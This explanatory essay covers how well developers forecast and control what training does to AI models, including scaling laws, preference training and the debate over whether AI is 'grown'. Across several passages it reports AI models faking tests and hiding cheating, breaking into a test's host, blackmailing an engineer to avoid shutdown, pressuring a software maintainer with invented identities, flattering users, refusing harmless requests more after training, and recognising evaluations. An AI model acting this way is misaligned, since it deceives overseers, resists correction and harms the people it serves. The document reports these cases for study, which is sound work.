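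The side effects often appeared in models other than the small one used in the search. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets had a similar effect on all five, as did 53% of the most surprising datasets. But many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

The size of the collection is good evidence that the earlier cases were not flukes, but not that such datasets are common, because a long enough search can find thousands of rare datasets.

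### How well people can predict the effects

Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. Each participant read several datasets and picked one of the eight behaviours for each. Ye and colleagues excluded four people who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 made 168 predictions and were right 63% of the time.

A random guess among the eight options was right half the time, because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours and the scoring counted any of those as correct. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted, the participants were right 21% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. By either count they did only a little better than chance, although they could read all the data.

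Experts might do better on ordinary training data, because the search had favoured datasets that were hard to predict. The 63% is therefore not a rate for ordinary data, just as Lehman's anecdotes didn't give a rate for evolved programs. But the test was also easier than real work in one way, because the participants knew that each dataset had a side effect and had a list of eight possibilities. A developer has no such list and doesn't know whether there is a side effect to find.

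GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, was right on 86% of the same test. In 57% of cases, it picked the behaviour that the search had aimed for, much more often than the researchers did. Otherwise, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown. Some of its score was therefore luck, because 67% of the datasets happened to have that effect. Someone who always gave that answer without reading anything would have scored about 67%, more than the human experts did.

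### Forecasts made before training

The same model did much worse on a different test. For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a specific fault, such as flattery or deception. They then trained the models to find out. On a set of questions where half the correct answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Picking the likeliest of several faults is evidently easier than judging whether a given fault will appear.

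One way to do better is to use the model's internal activity. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a model that had not been fine-tuned on the new dataset, ran it on that dataset, and averaged its internal activity over all the examples. They then asked the same model a test question, such as what its favourite animal was, and added a multiple of that average to its activity while it answered. If fine-tuning on the data would push the model towards pandas, adding the average should too. This took about a fifth of the computing time needed for fine-tuning, and often less.

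They tried the new method on data that people and language models had screened to remove any sign of the preference that training on it would cause. In one case, fine-tuning led Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name pandas in 63.4% of its answers. A search for suspicious keywords predicted 0%. The new method predicted 23.2%, which correctly indicated a rise but was little more than a third of the true rate. Results for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, show how much the forecasts varied in quality.

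| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low. For New York, the method predicted a small rise, but the preference almost vanished, even though the researchers had built that dataset to make the model favour New York.

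These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The forecast depends on how strongly the researchers add the average activity. They tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, but a developer who had not yet trained the model could not tell which strength would give the best forecast.

Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that developers could use before training. A language model reads a sample of the dataset and rates how strongly it pushes towards the fault in question and towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model to be trained already shows it. The team set the formula using weaker models and tested it on stronger ones and on new datasets.

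Given one case where the fault increased and one where it didn't, this forecaster gives the first the higher probability about 80% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The leading language models scored between 48% and 65% when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. The formula relied almost entirely on the rating for misbehaviour of any kind, which fits the persona selection model fairly well. A dataset that pushed hard towards one fault tended to cause many others.

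It is still uncertain whether such forecasts can give developers more control. Chen and colleagues used their ratings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real dataset of conversations, and trained models on the rest. In most cases, those models picked fewer bad answers on multiple-choice questions than models trained on the full dataset. But removing the examples made little difference in open-ended conversations, which are closer to how people use a chatbot.

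## Cases in which training produced what its designers wanted

Developers can forecast very well how accurately, on average, a finished model will predict text, though they are bad at forecasting the side effects of a dataset. They have also trained text predictors to be assistants that behave largely as intended. In one experiment with a much smaller system, researchers proved that training had found a rule that works for every possible input. That result goes further than the theorem about bonuses in reinforcement learning, which guarantees that the best policy remains the best but not that training will find it.

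### A formula for falling error

A model's prediction error falls as developers spend more computing on training it, and it falls so regularly that they can extend the curve to models they haven't trained. The formula for such a curve is a *scaling law*. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists many of them, including one that OpenAI published in 2020 with GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT:

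L = 2.57 × C^−0.048.

C is the amount of computing in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day. L is the average error, or *loss*. If the model gave probability p to the piece of text that came next, its error on that piece is −ln p, which is close to zero when the model confidently predicted the right piece and large when it confidently predicted a wrong one.

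GPT-3 used about 3,600 units of computing. For that amount, the formula gives a loss of 1.73, which corresponds to a typical p of about 18%. At any point on the curve, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.048, or about 0.895. A model with ten times GPT-3's computing should therefore have a loss of about 1.55, and one with a hundred times, about 1.39.

This can't go on forever, because the formula would eventually bring the loss close to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Several words could reasonably follow "my favourite colour is". Researchers therefore often add a floor, E:

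L = E + aC^−b.

*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains that this floor on the loss would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks, following a power law in the amount of compute.

Leaving out the floor can make a forecast inaccurate. In this made-up example, the floor is 1, and each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss above the floor by about 0.76.

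| Computing | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 | 1.38 |

An engineer can work out the last row from the three small runs alone. But if the engineer assumes the loss has no floor and extends the trend between the second and third runs, the forecast will be 1.15 instead of 1.38.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

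GPT-4 was too expensive for OpenAI to train repeatedly in search of good settings, so the company worked on methods that would behave the same way at every size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of these methods. Shortly after the main training run began, engineers fitted the formula with a floor to results from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. They then forecast GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. The forecast used no partial results from the main run and was highly accurate.

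OpenAI published the curve as a graph but did not give its constants. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* recovered the points from the image and estimated a floor of about 0.92 bits per word and an exponent of 0.12. With that exponent, using 10,000 times more computation reduces the loss above the floor to about a third of its previous value. A curve without a floor fitted the same points noticeably worse.

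OpenAI also tried to forecast a skill that people care about more directly, writing short Python functions, which the HumanEval problem set tests. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI published in detail, was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

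The report also includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. The task is to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### How accurate the forecasts are now

The best recent forecasts of loss have been within 1% of the actual result. Marin, a team that publishes its models and training recipes, registered a forecast for a model with 25 billion weights before training it. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for a smaller model in the same series, the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which took 300 times less computing than the run. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss for combinations of data and model sizes not used to fit its formula, with an average error of 0.15% and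 a maximum of 0.96%.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reanalyzed 245 public training runs from the older Chinchilla project. Two formulas fitted to the 221 smaller models predicted the 24 larger ones with average errors of 0.79% and 1.34%.

A small percentage error can still matter, because most of a model's loss may be impossible to remove. The Chinchilla researchers estimated this floor at 1.69. If a model's loss is 2.00, only 0.31 can be removed, and a 1% error in the forecast is 0.02, about a fifteenth of the removable part. By their formula, lowering the loss by that much would take roughly 50% more computing. An error of 0.2% corresponds to only about 9% more computing, so Marin's result is impressive by this stricter standard too.

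Forecasts from very small models are less reliable. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula to models with 14 and 30 million weights and predicted results for models with up to 600 million, with a typical error of about 8%. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced much of the unreliability at this scale to poor tuning. They couldn't see a scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings for each model size, but they could see one with 64 and estimate it accurately with 256.

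Even a well-tuned law becomes less certain the further one extends it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same formula to several independent samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data and then diverged, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor. The same problem affected their comparison of two positions for a normalisation layer. One design stayed ahead at every size if they assumed that both had the same floor, but the other eventually overtook it if they let the floors differ.

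*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve itself. In 2020 researchers concluded that developers with more computing should enlarge their models much faster than their datasets. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate, and Lourie and colleagues write that early language models were under-trained because developers had followed the earlier advice. Those models still improved with more computing, so a scaling law can appear sound even when developers divide their resources poorly between model size and data.

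With these limits, developers control the loss. They choose a target, estimate what it will cost, and get very close to it. But the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text.

### From an average to a particular ability

Suppose that one piece of text in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of arithmetic. If a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 99%, its loss on those pieces falls by about 4.6, but its average loss falls by only 0.00046. For a model with an average loss of 2.00, that is about 0.02%, or a tenth of the error in Marin's forecast. The forecast could therefore be right whether or not the model had learned the arithmetic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also criticizes average loss because it "averages away" changes on individual pieces of text, and proposes using the individual losses to forecast abilities.

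Loss is still a good guide to a model's overall ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that average results on a group of tests followed a single curve when plotted against loss, even for models trained in different ways. Lourie and colleagues cite similar evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they learned from the same data. So a developer who lowers the loss can expect a more capable model, but it is harder to know which abilities the model will have. A developer who changes the data can't rely on this relationship.

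The best-known argument about this concerns *emergent abilities*. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in smaller models and appeared in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' results. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the tests.

Scoring can make an ability that improves steadily seem to appear suddenly to someone who sees only the scores. For example, a sum with a ten-digit answer might count as right only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right is p, the chance of getting them all right is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, and when p is 99%, the score is 90%.

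Marin reports this pattern in its smaller models, whose accuracy on tests stays near chance while the probability they give to the right answers improves smoothly. The team therefore forecasts that probability first, then uses results from other models to convert it into accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2026) fits a scaling law directly to accuracy and extrapolates it to models with up to 6.7 times the training budget. This is a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's for loss, which covered a factor of 10,000.

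Better scoring doesn't remove all the surprises. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. On other tasks, performance gets worse as models grow, or gets worse and then recovers, as it did on Hindsight Neglect. Raising a rising number to the tenth power can't explain these declines, because the result also rises.

Schaeffer's side seems to have explained many of the sudden jumps, but the explanation helps a developer only if somebody has measured the right probability in smaller models. A person who needs the whole ten-digit answer will still find the model useless at one size and useful at another.

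### Making an assistant out of a text predictor

Lowering the loss makes a better text predictor, which may continue a question with three more questions. To make it answer, developers commonly use the human feedback described earlier. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B is

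1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model only approximates people's judgement and is less reliable on unusual answers that nobody has compared.

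OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. The two models also had different pre-training, so human feedback alone doesn't explain the preference. Comparing GPT-4 before and after this stage shows the effect of the feedback more clearly. OpenAI found that both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The feedback had left the model's knowledge about the same but changed how it dealt with people, as its designers wanted.

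Anthropic introduced a variant in 2022 that replaces many of the human judgements with a written list of principles, or *constitution*. A model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace people's in the reinforcement learning. This method lets designers state what they want in ordinary language, and outsiders can compare the constitution with what the model does.

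Most people who have used a chatbot have seen training produce the behavior its designers wanted. These successes are a large part of the case that AI is easy to control. But designers train a model on a sample of conversations, which gives it a tendency that holds in most other conversations. GPT-4o began flattering users even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery, because the rewards used in training didn't match the document.

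### Training a model to match its own rules

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) measured how closely Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, followed rules it had written about itself. They asked it to describe how it handled a type of request, such as requests involving personal data. Google's Gemini then wrote new requests that the model should refuse if its description was accurate. The model refused only 36% of them, which shows that a model can write a sensible rule and mostly fail to follow it. We can't infer from this figure how well Claude follows Anthropic's constitution, because Claude is a far more capable model and people wrote its constitution.

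Pres and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the model's rules and answers agree. Eight copies of the model, each told to take a different ethical view, judged whether an answer complied with the rule, and their average verdict was the reward. The researchers could apply this reward to the answers ("behaviour training") or to the rules ("explanation training").

The designers had to block some easy ways for the model to score well. A model can be perfectly consistent by promising to refuse every request and then doing so, so they added a reward for engaging with requests. Without further precautions, the model also tended to give "be safe" as its rule for every situation, which is hard to violate and gives users almost no information.

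On a standard set of harmful requests, behaviour training reduced the share that succeeded from 15.0% to 0.5%. But it also increased refusals of ordinary, harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

The training also seems to have made the model more predictable, although the model wasn't rewarded for that. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse or comply with 400 borderline requests, with or without seeing the rule. Pres and colleagues report Gemini's accuracy without the rule and a measure of how much the rule helped, from which readers can calculate its accuracy with the rule.

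| Training | Correct guesses without the rule | Correct guesses with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | about 71% |
| Behaviour | 78.5% | about 72% |
| Explanation | 73.2% | about 95% |

A simpler form of training, which rewarded answers the model judged it would endorse without using a written rule, did at least as well as behaviour training on the first measure. Gemini then guessed correctly 81.5% of the time. With 400 requests, the gap between 78.5% and 81.5% could easily be chance, and the rise from 73.0% to 78.5% is not conclusive either. Pres and colleagues think behaviour training pushed the model towards the generic behaviour of a well-behaved assistant, which an outsider can guess without help.

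Explanation training made the model's behavior much easier to predict from its rule, but sometimes it did this by weakening the rule rather than improving the behavior. One request asked the model to review university applications and identify minority candidates who might struggle with the university's "traditional values". The original model offered to help even though it had a rule against promoting discrimination. After explanation training, its rule excluded only extreme things such as recipes for explosives, so an outsider could correctly predict that it would still offer to help.

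The method also needs examples of the model both complying and refusing. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with nearly everything during training, so a vague rule and a precise one fitted its behaviour equally well, and explanation training achieved little. Pres and colleagues did not test the trained models on requests designed to break the rules, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour. Training strengthened the tendency they wanted, and it produced a good description of that tendency in one of the two models.

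### A rule that works for numbers of any length

The underdetermined examples so far have mostly turned out badly for the designers. An agent trained to get coins learned to move to the right, and Thompson's evolved circuit worked on only one chip. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes a case in which training repeatedly found the general rule, although the data allowed others.

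Researchers trained small networks to do arithmetic on a grid. At each step, the network reads one square, writes a symbol in it and moves. To produce the training data, the researchers wrote a correct program for the schoolbook method and recorded what it read, wrote and did at every step, but not its internal state, such as whether it was carrying a 1. One network learned binary addition from 25 of these recordings, with numbers of at most three digits. It then correctly added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest that the researchers tried. Adding the two largest 5,000-digit numbers takes about 50 million steps, and the network made no errors in any of them.

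The training data didn't determine this result. Papazov and colleagues constructed a false rule that matches the correct program on every sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They did the same for multiplication, with numbers of up to five digits. No amount of training data within those lengths could have excluded either rule.

They then looked at networks large enough to represent the false rules. For both addition and multiplication, five out of six versions, which differed in size and amount of data, passed the tests on very long numbers. Gradient descent evidently tended towards the general rule in this setting, much as it tended towards one particular pair of weights in the two-weight model. Algebra explains that earlier result, but nobody yet knows what causes the tendency in these larger networks or how reliable it is. Success also varied with the training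 schedule.

A network that passes a test on 5,000 digits may still fail on 5,001. Papazov and colleagues use the halting problem to show that no general method can choose a length at which it is safe to stop testing. They therefore converted trained networks into explicit tables of instructions, where each instruction gives the symbol to write and the direction to move for a given state and input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that eight of these tables are correct for every valid input, and the researchers checked the proofs. Some of the tables can run any program for a simple theoretical computer, though the networks they were converted from had trained on only five programs.

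The researchers can control what these tables do in every case, which neither a scaling law nor preference training makes possible. The guarantee for the original networks is weaker, because it holds if their internal values never drift too far during a long calculation, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

The researchers could prove so much partly because they knew exactly what they wanted. The correct answer to a sum is completely defined, and they had already written a program that produced it. Developers who train an assistant have no such program to copy or to check the result against.

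## The dispute over whether AI systems are grown or engineered

Researchers have proved that rules learned by small networks add numbers of any length correctly, but OpenAI didn't foresee that a reward for playfulness would make ChatGPT mention goblins so often. Some people conclude from this mixed record that developers grow AI systems and have little control over them, while others conclude that AI is easier to control than people or animals. Some critics think that describing AI as grown misleads the public about what developers know and which choices they made.

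### The argument that AI is grown

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likes a remark by his co-founder Chris Olah that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions that shape the growth but can't predict the exact structure that results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI draw a much gloomier conclusion from the same idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they accept that AI systems are code running on computers, but they think this code is very unlike handcrafted software. Another page on the book's website, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, compares language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers, they write,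 could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, but nobody can do this for the weights of a language model.

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate its output, so in one sense the weights fully explain what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with the example of a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how a differential works wants to know about the gears, and even a complete explanation in terms of quantum fields would not help.

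They also describe a case in which researchers did find the mechanism behind a model's mistake. In 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce had recorded which words and sentences most strongly activated each part of a small model, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When they asked the small model about 9.9 and 9.11, some of the most active parts were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. The mistake then made sense, because 9/11 comes after 9/9 in a calendar and verse 9:11 after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but pointed out that a similar mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

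The contrast with hand-written software is real but overstated. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Deep Blue's builders wouldn't have put in a gear without knowing what it did. That may be true of Deep Blue, but the engineers who maintained XCON, the expert system that checked computer orders, inherited thousands of rules from other people and often couldn't tell what a rule was for. Unlike a chatbot's developers, though, they could find the rule behind a mistake and read it.

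### Grok's antisemitic posts

MIRI makes the case in a short memo, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. Its first evidence is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users publicly on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", repeated stereotypes about Jews and praised Hitler. According to the memo, xAI had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was good evidence for them.

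According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added this line to Grok's system prompt over a weekend and removed it the following Tuesday. xAI gave the instruction to a model it had already trained, although the memo presents the episode as a result of how people make AI. A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so Grok's posts differ from ChatGPT's goblins, which OpenAI had trained into the weights.

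xAI blamed other instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's account, in which an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They were live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. By running experiments on the instructions, xAI's staff traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo extremist posts. The line in MIRI's memo is not among the three, though it resembles the first.

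But Musk also blamed the training. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes his complaint that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the underlying model.

The instructions and the training could both have been necessary. xAI's experiments show that the three lines changed Grok's behavior. Finding out how much the training mattered would require giving the same lines and posts to other models, which xAI didn't report doing. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) concluded that Grok's instructions and the material it learned from probably both played a role. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Grok in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* as an example of developers' limited control, and they too say in a footnote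 that such mishaps can have mixed causes.

The episode is good evidence that xAI couldn't predict the effect of a few sentences of plain English, but weaker evidence for the memo's claim that engineers can't fix the root of such problems. xAI found the lines responsible and removed them, and Musk wrote that the next foundation model should be much better. His hope may have been misplaced, but it makes sense only if the people who write a training procedure have some control over the result.

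Other changes to Grok's instructions had more predictable effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that on 11 July xAI told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and its answers moved further to the right. Its answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July. In May, an employee had added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt, and Grok repeated the claim in public. Although xAI had not authorized the change, the employee who made it seems to have had a good deal of control over Grok.

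A better example in the memo is Grok 4, which xAI released that same week. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial topic, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk might think. It had no instruction to do this. xAI then added an instruction for the model to answer from its own analysis.

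Some of the memo's other evidence bears more directly on training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked tests on hard coding problems, and one user found that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places harder to spot. OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise in which one of the target computers had failed to start. The model found a way into the program hosting the exercise and got the answer there. Nobody had asked for either result. But the memo lists only failures, so it can't show how limited developers' control is overall. A fair estimate would also count models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which hardly ever cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

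### The argument that AI is easy to control

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose took the opposite side in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They compared training a model with bringing up a child. Parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain. They can only set an example, reward and punish, and the child may rebel and do the opposite. Developers can see every weight, and they have algorithms that calculate how to change each one to get the behaviour they want. They also choose everything the model sees, and they can reset it and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Pope and Belrose called AI systems "white boxes" for this reason, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

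In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes wished that everyone would stop arguing about whether AI models are white or black boxes and agree on two facts. Developers can view and adjust all of a model's weights, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. But if a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it doesn't answer "banana". Aeroplane designers can probably explain much sooner why a plane behaves oddly in thin air.

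Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, likewise saw a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point. He and Belrose had meant that having the weights is an advantage because an algorithm can adjust them directly, even if the person using it has no idea how the model works.

In the model with two weights, gradient descent fitted the training case without the engineer needing to know what either weight did, but it left the answers to some new inputs to chance. Pope's reply is right that a developer who doesn't understand a model can still train it to do what the objective measures. It leaves out that the developer needs either some understanding of the model or a great many tests to find out what else the training has done.

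Samuel Marks, an author of *The Persona Selection Model*, agreed that developers have all these advantages over parents, but worried about how developers would use them. Being able to adjust every weight doesn't help developers if they adjust them towards the wrong thing. People who rate a model's answers reward what looks good to them, which isn't always what they want. If users press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy, a model could learn either to make them happy or to get them to press the button, and it isn't obvious which.

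The two sides also disagree about how much we can learn about later systems from today's. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to keep learning as it works, as people do, so the results of an experiment on today's version may not hold for tomorrow's. Belrose answered that developers could include this learning in their experiments. Soares thinks good behaviour in current models is no more reassuring than the fact that squirrels haven't invented birth control. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet they invented birth control once they were clever enough. Pope rejects the comparison because evolution and gradient descent work so differently. Soares's argument also creates a problem for MIRI's memo, because if current models' good behaviour is weak evidence about far more capable ones, their bad behaviour may be too.

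The psychologist Steven Pinker is more dismissive of the danger. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls stories about an AI that carries out a badly worded goal "self-refuting". He says they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it, and a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding what people meant. But testing can fail even when people don't hand over everything at once. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o before releasing it, but the tests didn't measure flattery. Soares agrees that a capable AI will be able to work out what people want, but he doubts that training will make it care.

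### What later evidence favours

The evidence since 2023 supports Pope and Belrose most clearly on the value of repeatable experiments, of a kind no parent or animal trainer could run. Researchers learned most of what they know about emergent misalignment by training copies of one model on slightly different data. Google measured the effect of its misplaced penalty by comparing two similar training runs.

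However, such experiments are less useful if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Soares predicted that AI systems would find ways to tell simulations from the real world, and by 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 could usually do so when asked. That September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods: "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard".

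The evidence is less favourable to the idea that choosing all the data gives developers control. When machine-learning researchers tried to predict the effects of datasets built to be surprising, they did little better than chance. Training occasionally has the opposite of its intended effect, as with Pope and Belrose's rebellious child. One dataset that researchers built to make a model favour New York City almost eliminated that preference. But the researchers had removed every explicit sign of the preference from the data, which few developers would do. Ordinary post-training usually pushes a model in the intended direction.

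Pope and Belrose also argued that gradient descent would remove a secret plan to harm people, because the parts of the model that held the plan could do something more useful. There is some evidence for a weaker version of this claim. Further training on good examples removed most of the hidden misalignment from a version of GPT-4o, although nobody had located it in the weights. But in Google's accidental run, silent shortcuts became more common, because under the penalty staying silent earned a higher score. Gradient descent removes hidden behaviour when that improves the score, and it can produce such behaviour for the same reason. Neither case involved anything like a long-term plan.

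Byrnes and Soares have so far been right that people don't understand the weights. Researchers can find patterns inside a model that affect its behaviour, but when they removed one model's misalignment pattern from another model, the second model's behaviour got worse. Work on the problem is growing. Axios reports that Google DeepMind has released tools for finding gaps between what a model writes in its reasoning and what is happening inside it.

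Still, developers don't always need to understand the weights. OpenAI explained the goblins within months by examining its rewards and its training data. The explanation was enough for the company to remove the reward responsible, though it wasn't the complete one Byrnes had in mind.

AI may well be easier to control than people, but it also needs to be, because a flattering update to ChatGPT can reach a large share of its users within days, far more people than a flattering employee could mislead. Developers also have to use the control they have. Byrnes warned that people might not adopt an easy technical solution even if one exists. Anthropic, for instance, took a long time to notice a training error that Redwood Research thought a simple spot check would probably have caught.

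### Whether the metaphor hides what people know and choose

Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, likes how the metaphor of growing AI systems shows that people can create something without fully understanding it. A gardener chooses the soil, the seeds and the amount of water, but doesn't directly control how the plant grows. But he objects that the metaphor leaves unclear which things are unknown, and a great deal is known. Developers know what they trained the model to do, how the training adjusted the weights, what the weights are, and the exact calculation that turns an input into an output.

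Trott thinks nobody has a thorough account of which abilities will develop as a by-product of learning to predict text, or knows in detail how the weights produce them. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes. To their surprise, it also learns to drive. They can inspect every cog, but they don't know which ones make it steer. This analogy is more useful than comparing an AI system to a plant, because it separates what the builders know from what they don't.

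Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, makes a more political objection. He accepts that nobody can trace how a model's weights link one word to another. But he thinks AI companies use this mystery to make their products seem more impressive and to draw attention away from things they could disclose, such as the system prompt, the training data, how they chose that data, and how they filter the model's answers. He points out that a company that withholds its rules has made a policy decision.

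The Grok case supports him because xAI could name the lines responsible without knowing what any weight did. xAI had published Grok's system prompt after the incident in May, so outsiders could see the "politically incorrect" instruction.

Salvaggio is less convincing when he plays down the behaviour itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. He calls this unsurprising because the testers had left it only two choices, blackmail or accepting the shutdown. But it accepted the shutdown in the other 16% of runs, so the scenario didn't force it to blackmail, and a company would want it to accept in much closer to 100%. He also writes that whatever appears most often in the data appears most often in the output. That doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure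 code suggested poisoning a husband, when nothing in that dataset was about killing anyone.

Critics make a similar complaint about the phrase "going rogue". Ahmed (2026) argues in *‘Going rogue’* that such language suits technology companies, because people who think an AI acted by itself are less likely to hold its makers responsible. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that Anthropic's models, in one incident, were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

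That description doesn't fit the most serious case in Ahmed's own article. While UK AISI was testing agents built on Anthropic's Mythos model, one tried to insert malicious code into a software project that anyone can contribute to. It invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute said this had happened "without specific prompting". People had built the agent, given it a task and connected it to the internet, but they hadn't told it to do this. Calling the agent "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that nobody is answerable, but so is saying that it followed orders.

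### Answering for what nobody predicted

Ahmed also quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who describes a "shell game" in which the designer, the company that deploys a system, its business customers and its users can each blame someone else. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when machines learn, there may be nobody to hold responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his definition of a *responsibility gap*, where our usual ways of assigning responsibility seem unjust because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

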